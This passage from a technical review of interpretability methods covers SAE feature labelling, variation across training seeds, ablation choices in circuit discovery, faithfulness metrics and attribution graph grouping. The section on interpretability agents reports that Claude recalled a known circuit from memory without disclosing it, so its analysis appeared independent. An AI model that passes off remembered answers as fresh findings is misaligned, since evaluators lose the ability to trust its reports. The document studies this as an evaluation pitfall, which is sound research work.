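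The sample probably exaggerates the problem. Nearly all of the most common labels concern singular and plural forms, so the experts seem to have labelled many features from one small area of grammar, and a random sample would have more varied labels. The preprint's counts for the two models add up to 747 features, and the one duplicate it mentions does not explain the drop to 722. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide even more often, but he did not test this.

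The usual scores cannot reveal the problem because they only measure whether a label predicts when its own feature is active. "Plural nouns" could score well for all 101 features. McCann proposes a discrimination score that compares a feature with its most similar neighbours. A judge sees two texts, one that activates only the feature and one that activates only the neighbour, and uses the label to pick the text that activates the feature. If the label fits both features equally well, the judge is right about half the time. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, this takes roughly 32 times as much computation as an ordinary score, and McCann has not yet tried it on real labels. He also proposes dividing the ordinary score by the number of features with the same label, which takes less computation, but rewording "plural nouns" as "nouns in the plural" would avoid the penalty.

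### Letting language models write the labels

A typical SAE has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many to label by hand. Researchers therefore give a feature's examples to a language model, the explainer, which writes the label. A second model, the scorer, reads the label and predicts when the feature is active. Automating these steps removes the analyst's wording and makes the procedure easier to repeat, but someone still has to choose the prompt, the examples, the explainer and the metric.

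The prompt affects how general the labels are. Liu, Li and colleagues ask for a concise description with explicit exclusions, and a prompt without that request would probably produce broader labels.

Kim and colleagues used three explainers: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They report that different explainers often contradict each other about the same feature, but they did not measure how often. Some of the differences may come from the examples, because Llama received the 20 sampled examples, while the other two models' descriptions were taken from Neuronpedia and based on different inputs. DECODE splits the three descriptions into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings, and treats a phrase as more reliable if several explainers produced it. This helps with random errors but not with errors the explainers share, so Kim and colleagues also score each description.

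Some researchers use three metrics to score how well a label describes a feature. In detection, the scorer reads a text and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the scorer sees a text with some words marked and decides whether those words activate the feature. The third metric compares the label's meaning with that of the texts and needs no scorer. A label can pass on one metric and fail on another. Suppose a feature is active only on the dollar signs around formulas. The label "mathematical text" would do well in detection, because the dollar signs occur in mathematical texts, but badly in fuzzing, because the label fits words that don't activate the feature. A high score also doesn't prove that a feature is meaningful, since other researchers have obtained similar scores from randomly initialised networks.

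Scores also depend partly on which model assigns them. When Liu, Li and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Pro with GPT-5.6 Sol as the scorer and kept the evidence and rules the same, the two models' pass decisions matched 87.1% of the time for descriptions of a feature's output and 80.4% of the time for the link between input and output.

An automated system can also revise a label until it passes. Liu, Li and colleagues built one that allows up to ten rounds of revision, and the share of features that passed all its tests rose from 8% to 80%. Some of this rise comes from better descriptions, which should score higher. But the system can also write new test prompts during revision, so a score can rise because the test has changed. The final pass rate would be more convincing if it were measured on test prompts that the system had not used for revision.

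### How three experts used the same tool

DECODE has people check the automated labels. Three experts each spent about two hours deciding whether the features of one SAE were well explained and, if not, what had gone wrong. They used the same 16,384 features, descriptions, scores and written guide. Each judged about 90 to 110 features in full, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest.

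| Final category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| No coherent pattern in the examples | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Description misses a pattern in the wording | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Description misses the topic or context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| One concept split arbitrarily between two features | 57 | 18 | 42 |

The experts broadly agree that about half of the features are well explained and that most of the others have no coherent pattern, but they disagree widely on the rarer problems. The second expert's total for missed wording is 17 times the first's. The classifier extrapolated these totals from six features that the second expert labelled by hand and three that the first did, so most of the gap reflects how it extended a few decisions. On features that more than one expert had judged by hand, kappa between pairs of experts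 was 0.481 to 0.663, and they differed mainly in how strictly they separated "well explained" from "no coherent pattern".

The experts also worked in different orders. The first and third read a feature's examples and formed their own idea before looking at the machine's descriptions. The second read the descriptions first. For one feature, this expert read "missing", found few matches in the examples and rejected the description, but later looked more closely, found phrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. This happened with three features. Kim and colleagues attribute it to anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information received, and recommend showing the examples first. The advice is sensible, but only one expert read the descriptions first, so the study cannot separate the effect of the order from that expert's habits.

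The first expert disregarded the scores, the second consulted them but never changed a decision because of them, and the third said they had little influence.

Combining the experts' judgements improved the result. Kim and colleagues compared the judgements with a reference set that one of them had labelled with help from a language model. On a scale up to 1 that weights all five categories equally, the individual experts scored 0.37 to 0.41, barely above the 0.36 from fixed score thresholds, while the three together scored 0.62. Voting on disputed features added a net 9 correct labels, whereas replacing the classifier's guesses with another expert's hand-made labels added 158. The result therefore supports checking more features by hand more than it supports majority voting. The comparison also favours the group, because the reference set contained only features that at least one expert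 had labelled by hand.

### Features that change with the random seed

Even analysts who label in the same way may have different features to label, because training an SAE starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the seed. In an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on part of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs, a newer type that keeps a fixed number of features active, depended on the seed more than an older type did.

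The percentage depends on what counts as the same feature. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which follows Paulo and Belrose's approach, gives a strict definition. Each feature has one direction for detecting it in the model's activations and another for writing it back. A program pairs the features of two SAEs twice, once using each direction. A feature counts as shared only if both pairings agree and both similarities exceed 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A lower cut-off would give a higher percentage.

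The features that fail to reappear may matter less than their number suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activations and predict its output. Unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text, but as a group they can still capture something real. Two SAEs can capture the same small region of the model's activity but divide it into different features, so the labels for one SAE's features may not fit the other's. Similarly, two surveyors can map the same field accurately using axes that point in different directions.

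Some researchers reply that consistency should be a training goal. *Position* (2025) argues that the field should prioritise it and report it with a standard measure, the average similarity between matched features from different runs. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) designed a method with this aim. An ordinary SAE calculates in a single step how active each feature is, while their method searches for the best combination of features for each input. Its features were 17.6% more consistent across seeds than the average for six types of SAE, although a comparison with the best of the six would be more informative.

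Consistent features may not be the ones the model uses, because a training method can make the same mistake every time. Choi and colleagues therefore also tested their method on artificial data with known features and recovered them almost perfectly, but nobody knows the true features of a real language model.

Many analysts avoid the issue by using a published SAE. Everyone then labels the same features, but those features come from one training run. The experts who tested DECODE and the two researchers who rated 40 features all used published SAEs for Gemma 2, so their agreement does not show that analysts who trained their own SAEs would have found the same features. An analyst can check this by training a second SAE with a new seed and seeing which labelled features reappear.

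## Finding the circuit behind a behaviour

A model's answer usually depends on many components, so beyond labelling individual components, the analyst has to work out which ones produce the answer and how they connect. Circuit discovery does this by ablating parts of the model and measuring how the output changes. The analyst writes prompts and chooses a contrasting input, an ablation method and a metric, then scores the components or the edges between them and drops those below a cut-off.

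The most studied example is indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the same task as in the sentence about Anna and Tom. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads.

### From prompts to a circuit

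Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. The templates define the behaviour, so the circuit explains how the model completes sentences like these and may not apply to others.

The contrasting input resembles the prompt but lacks the information that determines the answer. The researchers used three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". This sentence still calls for a name, but no name occurs twice, so there is no single right answer. If they had instead kept two names and made Mary the giver, the comparison would have missed any head that only signals that some name has occurred twice, because such a head would behave the same way on both inputs.

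Analysts usually compare the two inputs by activation patching. They run the model on both and save the activations, then rerun it on one input with one component's activation replaced by the one saved from the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions. Noising puts an activation from the contrasting input into the original run to find what breaks the behaviour, while denoising puts an original activation into the contrasting run to find what restores it. The two can give different results. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, denoising one restores the answer, but noising one doesn't break it. If the model needs both components, noising one breaks the answer, but denoising only one doesn't restore it.

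The metric turns the change in output into a number. Wang and colleagues used the logit difference, which is the model's raw score (logit) for "Mary" minus its score for "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them. The average probability of the right name was 49%, because the model also assigns probability to other words. If a head raises the scores of all names equally, ablating it lowers the probability of "Mary" but leaves the logit difference unchanged. An analyst who uses the logit difference will therefore leave this head out of the circuit.

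*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) finds that the method used to corrupt the input can also change an analysis's result. It recommends swapping words in the prompt and gives tentative evidence that some other methods make the model behave abnormally.

Analysts can score whole components or single edges. ACDC, an automated method that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, tests edges one at a time. It replaces the value an edge carries with the value from the contrasting input, and removes the edge if the model's predictions change by less than a threshold. Testing every edge is slow, so many analysts use edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates each edge's effect by multiplying a gradient by the difference between the two activations. A more accurate version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points, as integrated gradients does for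 input variables.

The threshold determines the size of the circuit. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tried 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.000001. Moving one step up or down from the threshold they chose made the circuits two to three times smaller or larger.

The analyst also decides which parts of the model to search. Wang and colleagues searched only the attention heads, not the MLP blocks, which process each position in the text separately. Ablating all MLP blocks after the first layer stops the model from doing the task, so the 26 heads are not the whole mechanism.

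### What different ablations measure

Suppose a model's output is a + b. On the input of interest, a is 6 and b is 3, so the output is 9. Over many inputs, a averages 5 and b averages 0.

| Component | Value on this input | Average value | Drop under zero ablation | Drop under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| b | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Zero ablation ranks a first, and mean ablation ranks b first. With a cut-off of 2, zero ablation keeps both components and mean ablation keeps only b. The results differ because zero ablation measures how much of the output a component supplies, while mean ablation measures how much it contributes to the difference between this input and a typical one. Most of a's contribution is present on every input, so it counts towards a's score under zero ablation but hardly at all under mean ablation.

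In the sentence about Mary and John, *a* could be a head that raises the scores of all names after "gave a drink to", and *b* could be a head that raises the score of "Mary" in particular. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) advises analysts to use zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean ablation if they only want to know how the model picks the right name.

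Zero ablation can put the model in a state that no real input produces, because later components may rely on *a* being around 5. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero ablation, so they used mean ablation instead. They then had to choose which sentences to average over. They chose the three-name sentences, because an average over the original sentences would have preserved the information that a name occurs twice.

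Resample ablation uses the value from one other input instead of an average. If a is 7 and b is 1 on that input, replacing a raises the output by 1 and replacing b lowers it by 2. Another input would give different numbers, so analysts repeat the test with many inputs.

The correct circuit can depend on the ablation even when the model's algorithm is known. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a program rather than trained. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge belongs to the circuit, but resample ablation replaces it with identical information, which makes the edge unnecessary. Earlier researchers had used resample ablation to test three discovery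 methods but compared the results with the zero-ablation circuit, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues compared edge-level versions of the methods with the resample-ablation circuit, all three recovered it perfectly.

### When a backup hides a component

Ablating components one at a time can miss important ones. Suppose component A adds 3 to the output, and component B adds nothing unless A is missing, in which case it adds 3. Ablating either one alone leaves the output unchanged, so both seem unimportant.

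| Ablated | A adds | B adds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each component scores zero on its own, although A normally produces the entire output. A method that removes components one by one will keep whichever it tests last. If it tests A first, the output stays at 3, so the method removes A. B is then essential, so the circuit is B. If it tests B first, the circuit is A. The two circuits share no components, and both reproduce the output.

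Wang and colleagues found backups of this kind in GPT-2 small. Some heads copy the right name to the output, and others take over only when the researchers ablate the first group. Ablating components in groups can reveal backups, but there are too many possible groups to test them all.

### How the test affects a circuit's score

After finding a circuit, the analyst tests its faithfulness, meaning how well it reproduces what the full model does. Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside their circuit and calculated

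faithfulness = 100% × logit difference of the circuit / logit difference of the full model

The circuit scored 87%. A score above 100% means the circuit favours "Mary" more strongly than the full model does, which can happen if the circuit omits heads that work against the right answer. A negative score means the circuit favours "John".

Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other settings. They list six choices that define an ablation test: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths, which replacement value to use, which positions in the text to ablate, whether to destroy or restore the signal, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. Each of the seven earlier papers they compared used a different combination. The circuit scored above 100% under some combinations and below 0% under others.

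| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole components | Higher |
| Use resample ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower |
| Ablate at every position in the text, not only at specified ones | Lower |
| Average over more three-name sentences for mean ablation | Higher |
| Use "John and Mary … John" instead of "Mary and John … John" | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

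The score also depends on whether the analyst averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 2 and 1. Averaging first gives 2.25 for the model and 1.5 for the circuit, so the score is 67%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, so the average score is 125%. The second method gives great weight to prompts on which the full model's logit difference between the two names is close to zero. Some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

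Some settings are more appropriate than others. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as edges at particular positions, so a test that ablates edges at those positions matches their claim best. It gave a median well over 100%, which suggests that the original 87% was not a close measure of how well the circuit reproduces the model. Other choices have no right answer. Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. The circuit was never right with resample ablation, because every replacement value came from an athlete in a different sport and pushed the model towards that sport. It did much better with mean ablation. The researchers who found this circuit were looking for where the model recalls the fact, not for a circuit that works by itself, so the low score does not refute them.

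Bayat Makou and colleagues found an even larger effect from a choice that papers often leave unstated. Many tests keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. In the largest model they studied, this raised the accuracy of one set of edges by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only those edges, so much of the circuit's apparent success came from edges outside it.

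### How much circuits vary

Using a different test changes the score of a fixed circuit, and using different data or settings can change which circuit the analyst finds. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this second kind of variation in GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. They used three tasks: identifying indirect objects, making verbs agree with their subjects, and completing a range of years with an end year later than the start year.

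Even a single edge can matter much more for one prompt than for another. When each edge's effect in GPT-2 small was measured exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, because the approximation adds its own errors.

Méloux and colleagues then created 100 new datasets by bootstrapping, or drawing prompts at random from the original set with repeats allowed. They ran EAP-IG on each, and the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.561. The overlap was higher for newly generated prompts (0.790) and paraphrased ones (0.799). They conclude that circuits are more robust to changes in wording than to sampling noise. This is doubtful, because newly generated prompts are also a random sample and should vary at least as much as resampled ones. The averages are also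 not fully comparable, since they did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts.

Changing the settings had a larger effect. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 edges for the years task and another gave a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only 3 edges, an overlap of 0.086. Their answers differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of prompts, so an analyst could not have used accuracy to choose between them.

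The paper also reports an overlap of only 0.071 between two circuits for indirect objects, but this is weaker evidence because both circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. If neither circuit reproduces the behaviour, it isn't surprising that they contain different edges.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that analysts run at least 100 bootstrap samples and call a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8, a figure they present as tentative. This test would show whether another sample of prompts would have given a similar circuit, but not the effect of a setting that stays the same in all 100 runs.

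### Several explanations that pass the same test

More data would reduce sampling noise but would not help if several explanations fit the model equally well, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for this problem in networks small enough to check every possible circuit.

One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Two algorithms for this are

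- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The researchers first listed every circuit that computed XOR perfectly by itself, and found 85. They then interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate such as "A or B". The circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each. These interpretations give the same answers but use different intermediate steps.

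The same circuit can have many interpretations because the analyst has to decide which activations count as "on". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the inputs. The line between "off" and "on" can go in three places, and each makes the neuron a different gate. Three options for each of six neurons would give 3^6 = 729 combinations, although not all of them would form a consistent algorithm.

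The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so even this stricter causal test could not show which algorithm the network used.

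No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five.

These counts probably overstate the practical problem in one respect, because the search did not require circuits to be minimal and some of the 85 may differ only by an edge that has no effect. A network trained on several logic functions at once also had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. Language models learn far more than four tasks, which may limit the alternatives, but nobody can list all the circuits in a language model to check. However, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that recognises handwritten digits.

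Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation need not be unique to be useful. An analyst who only wants to predict or control the output can use any explanation that does this well. But these tests cannot establish that the network computes "A or B" as an intermediate step.

### Can different circuits be one mechanism?

The main reply to these findings, from Bayat Makou and colleagues, is that circuits with different edges can implement the same mechanism. They studied a copying task in which the model reads a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and should continue with D. The rule is the same for all words, so the researchers varied only how common the prompt words were in the training data. They used four frequency bands and a mixed control, with three sets of prompts for each. Using ACDC, they found 75 circuits in five Pythia models, open language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion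 parameters.

The circuits for different bands looked different. Their average overlap ranged from 0.76 in the smallest model to 0.37 in the largest, slightly below the overlap between circuits for the same band. An analyst could have concluded from this that the models use different mechanisms to copy rare and common words.

The researchers tested this by running each circuit on the other bands' prompts. In the largest model, circuits were right on 88% of prompts from their own band and 86% from other bands. The difference was at most about 3 percentage points in every model. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy, except in the smallest model, where the estimate was unreliable. Results were similar for subject–verb agreement.

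A test like this is only convincing if it can also detect different mechanisms. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or give a memorised answer, depending on the prompt's first word. Six models demonstrably used different components for these two rules. In these models, the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other, so the test can detect a large difference between mechanisms.

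The researchers also found evidence that does not depend on the circuits. They took the model's internal state from a prompt in one band and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another band. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

The paper's headline figure is harder to interpret. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges specific to one band, which they define as those found in only one condition. Accuracy on other bands rose 81% to 97% as much as it did on that band. However, in all five models the gain on the same band equals the whole difference in accuracy between the common edges and the full circuit, and the paper reports elsewhere that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. This suggests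 that the test added every edge outside the common set, including many that several bands share, which would make good transfer less surprising. The simpler test of running whole circuits on other bands does not have this problem.

In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were right on 92.1% of prompts with common words, but circuits for common words were right on only 71.7% of prompts with rarer words, a difference the averages don't show. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer words contain more edges. That explanation is plausible, but it still means these circuits are not fully interchangeable. The pattern did not recur consistently in subject–verb agreement.

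Mahale tested whether circuits succeed and fail on the same prompts. In the four larger Pythia models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong in 78% to 93% of cases. Nearly the same range would be expected by chance. Two circuits that are each right on 88% of prompts would agree on 79% by chance, and two that are right on 96% would agree on 92%. The circuits may therefore make most of their mistakes on different prompts, so the choice of circuit can affect which errors the analyst predicts. Agreement was no higher within a band than between bands, so the result doesn't suggest a special mechanism for rare words.

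The reply also covers only some of an analyst's choices. It shows that changing the words, with the method fixed, can give different circuits for one mechanism, but changing the method had worse effects. In the largest model, EAP-IG circuits of the same size as ACDC's were right on only 2% of prompts, and circuits found with resample ablation nearly stopped working under zero ablation.

Two analysts with different circuits can therefore treat the difference as harmless if each circuit works about as well on the other's prompts under the same ablation, the circuits make mostly the same mistakes, and the analysts' conclusions depend only on what the circuits share. In the copying task, nearly all the heads that find the earlier sequence and copy the next word belong to the shared edges, so a claim about this mechanism would still hold if the circuit changed. A list of the exact edges would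 not hold, and neither would Mahale's conflicting claims about early and late layers.

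## Grouping components and describing their roles

Circuit discovery produces a list of components and edges. To explain the behaviour, the analyst still has to group the components, say what each group does and describe how the groups fit together. For example, in the circuit for the sentence about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues distinguished name movers, which copy the right name to the output, from previous-token heads, which copy information from one word to the next.

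Analysts have more components to group and describe when the components are features. An attribution graph contains the features that are active on one prompt, with estimates of how strongly they influence one another and the output. The features usually come from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but imitates the computation of an MLP block. Birardi and Paulo (2026) report in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* that a graph for one short factual prompt in Gemma 2 2B routinely has 600 to 5,000 features.

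Analysts make such a graph readable by merging features into supernodes, groups that they name and treat as one concept. For "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the supernodes might be "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin", which contains features that make "Austin" more likely as the next word. If the strongest edges run from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", the analyst concludes that the model first recalls the state and then its capital. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) cites an estimate that annotating one graph by hand takes one to two researcher-hours.

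### Decisions in a manual grouping

The analyst first decides how much of the graph to keep. Patel and colleagues kept about 585 features per graph with one pruning threshold and 40 to 80 with a stricter one.

The analyst next decides which of the remaining features to group. Birardi and Paulo kept 1,182 features for the Dallas prompt, and their automated method put 458 of them into eight supernodes. A published human annotation for the same prompt has 21 features in five supernodes. The grouped features carry 53% of the influence from the prompt to the output in the automated version and 30% in the human one. A reader can't tell from a diagram of the five human-labelled supernodes that most of the influence bypasses them.

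The same features can also fit either a broad group or a narrow one. For a prompt that asks for the season after spring, a human annotator made a general group for seasons, while the automated method of Patel and colleagues made one called "say summer", which names the answer.

Some components fit more than one group. Birardi and Paulo note that when a feature has several meanings, analysts keep it in a supernode for the meaning that suits the prompt. The same feature could therefore have a different name in another graph. In one published circuit for tracking which object is in which box, one attention head belongs to three of the four groups.

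Finally, the analyst decides what evidence to read, which in manual work is mostly the texts that activate a feature most and the words the feature promotes. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the nearby text is enough to explain why neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are active. The eight preceding tokens explained the activity well only in the first three layers. In later layers, an analyst who reads only the words around the highlighted one can miss what caused the activation.

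### Comparing an agent with published experts

Automating this work would remove some of the analyst's decisions, but testing the result requires something to compare it with. For this comparison, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, used explanations published by human experts. They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from Anthropic, and gave it the components of six known circuits. Two of the circuits identify indirect objects. The other four compare years, complete acronyms, recall the colour of an object and track objects in boxes.

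The agent studied each component separately. In each round it read the latest results, proposed several hypotheses and chose new experiments, such as patching an activation or checking which words a head attends to. It needed an average of 4.5 rounds per component. Claude then grouped the components by their descriptions, and GPT-5 matched each description to one of the published ones.

The agent's explanations often matched the experts', though rarely for a whole circuit. A simpler system, in which Claude read a fixed set of results once and could not run experiments, did about as well.

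The matching probably overstates agreement, because GPT-5 had to choose among the published descriptions. The circuit for comparing years has only two groups, so random matching would be right half the time. Matching can also hide differences. The experts described one head as copying the recipient's name to the output. In one run, the agent added that the head works only for human names, not for companies. A judge could reasonably match the two descriptions without checking the claim about companies.

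The published explanations were a poor standard for scoring the agent. Experts had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this behaviour. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. The label has some basis, because 42% is far more than chance would predict in a long text and the experts had studied the head on indirect-object sentences. But without a stated scope, it implies that the head consistently attends to the previous token, which it doesn't, and an agent that described the head more accurately would lose points.

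The researchers found a similar problem in the box-tracking circuit. Its largest group contains 40 "value fetcher" heads, which supposedly find the right object and copy it to the output. On 500 examples, some of them promoted a wrong object, made the right answer less likely, or did not attend mainly to the right object, so a name that describes the typical head well can still be wrong about others in the group.

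Claude may also agree with experts because it remembers published work. Without running any experiments, it could list the heads in the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small and say what each does. It did not recognise the box-tracking circuit, but it guessed an algorithm much like the published one. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned that it knew the indirect-object task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper, so a reader of the output would not have noticed that it already knew the task.

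Haklay and colleagues tested how much the systems relied on memory by mixing the experimental results for this circuit with scrambled ones. Accuracy fell substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled. Memory alone can't explain this drop, because an agent that ignored its experiments would have done equally well with scrambled results. Below 70%, accuracy hardly changed, which could mean either that Claude remembered the answer or that it could still detect the pattern in the remaining real results.

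### Testing groups by swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping them should hardly change the model's output. They swap the weights that determine which tokens each head attends to, and separately those that determine what it outputs. They measure how much each swap changes the model's next-word probabilities on 40 examples, and use the average of the two changes as the distance between the heads.

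A good grouping should have short distances within groups and long distances between them. The silhouette score measures this for each head:

score = (distance to nearest other group − distance within own group) / the larger of the two

A head with an average distance of 0.2 to its own group and 0.5 to the nearest other group scores 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. If the distances were reversed, it would score −0.6.

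| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups scored higher than random ones for every circuit, so the experts had found real structure. But their score for the coloured-objects circuit was close to zero, so heads in different groups were about as interchangeable as heads in the same group. The agent's best run scored higher than the experts on three circuits, but this compares the best of fifteen attempts with a single published grouping. Groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the experts', except on Pythia-160M, where there was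 almost no correlation.

The test covers only attention heads, so it could not be used on the year-comparison circuit, which also contains MLP blocks. It may also give wrong results for some heads. Two heads that barely affect the output will seem interchangeable whatever they do, and two heads with the same role in different layers may fail the test because they take their input in different forms.

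More importantly, the test score doesn't depend on the labels. An analyst could swap "name mover" and "previous-token head" without changing it. Interchangeability can therefore support the claim that certain heads belong together, but the analyst needs other evidence for what they do.

### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo group features by fixed rules. A language model writes four or five probes, which are short prompts that resemble the original but vary its content, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". A program records how active each feature is on every word and assigns it the first role in this list whose conditions it meets:

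| Role | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Detector for one word | Most active on the same word in at least 80% of probes |
| "Say X" | Most active on words like "is" and "the", in layer 7 or later |
| Relationship | Activity spread widely over the probe |
| Concept | Most active on content words, or in one of the earliest layers |

The program then merges features with the same role and name. It named one feature "say capital" because in the probes the feature was active on "as" and "the", most strongly on a "the" just before "capital". In the original prompt the feature was most active on "is", so an analyst looking only at that prompt might have taken it for a detector of that word.

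This makes the grouping easy to audit, since anyone can look up which threshold put a feature in its group. Judgement is still needed to set the thresholds, which Birardi and Paulo adjusted on pilot circuits before the main experiment. For example, if a feature in layer 6 meets every condition for "say X" except the one about layers, the program leaves it out unless its activity is spread widely enough to count as a relationship. The same feature in layer 7 would get a name. The researchers based this layer boundary on what they had seen in Gemma 2 2B, so another model would probably need a different one.

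They test the groups by trying to change the model's answer. For example, they suppress the features grouped under Ohio and its capital, amplify those for Texas, and check whether the model now names Austin. With Texas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the source, this worked for 40 states. It worked for 38 with the human annotation of the Texas graph and for none with random features. Choosing the most influential features regardless of their labels worked for at most 6.

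Both sets of labels clearly did better than random features, but a difference of two states doesn't show that the automated groups are better than the hand-picked ones. The hand-picked result also depends partly on the automated method, which supplied the groups for the 49 source states in both cases. The 21 hand-picked features did nearly as well as the much larger automated grouping, so the test can't settle how many features an account should include.

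The reported success rate across all 2,450 pairs of states is 72.8%, but this figure depends heavily on choices the researchers made after seeing results. For each pair, they tried seven combinations of city, state and capital features and counted a success if any of them worked. If none did, they searched for a better amplification strength.

| Choice of features and strength | Successful swaps |
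|---|---|
| City, state and capital, fixed strength | 31.5% |
| State and capital, fixed strength | 43.6% |
| Best of seven combinations for each pair, fixed strength | 69.8% |
| Best of seven combinations, with a search for strength | 72.8% |

Random features succeeded in only 0.7% of pairs, even with the same search for strength and three attempts per pair, so selection does not explain the gap between labelled and random features. But an analyst who must pick one combination in advance should expect a success rate closer to 44% than 73%.

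The same method redirected 77.8% of pairs for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters' first names. A group's name can mislead. In one failure, Birardi and Paulo amplified the "company" features for Oculus, and the model continued with "Rift", the company's product, instead of naming the founder, Palmer Luckey. They suggest that the group represents the product rather than the company.

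Suppressing the old answer was weak evidence for the labels, because random features suppressed it even more strongly in three of the four domains. The method also depends on a list of 87 English function words, and it gave incoherent results on a French prompt until the researchers added French function words. All four domains use questions that require recalling two linked facts, so its performance on other kinds of reasoning is unknown.

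### Clustering by influence with ADAG

Arora and colleagues group neurons by what activates them and how they affect the output. For each neuron, their automated system, ADAG, computes one profile of how much each word of the prompt contributes to the neuron's activity and another of how much the neuron raises or lowers the score of each likely next word. These profiles cover the whole prompt, which avoids the problem with reading only nearby text.

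Two neurons count as similar only if both profiles match. ADAG sets negative similarities to zero and combines the two values with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either value is low:

similarity = 2 × input similarity × output similarity / (input similarity + output similarity)

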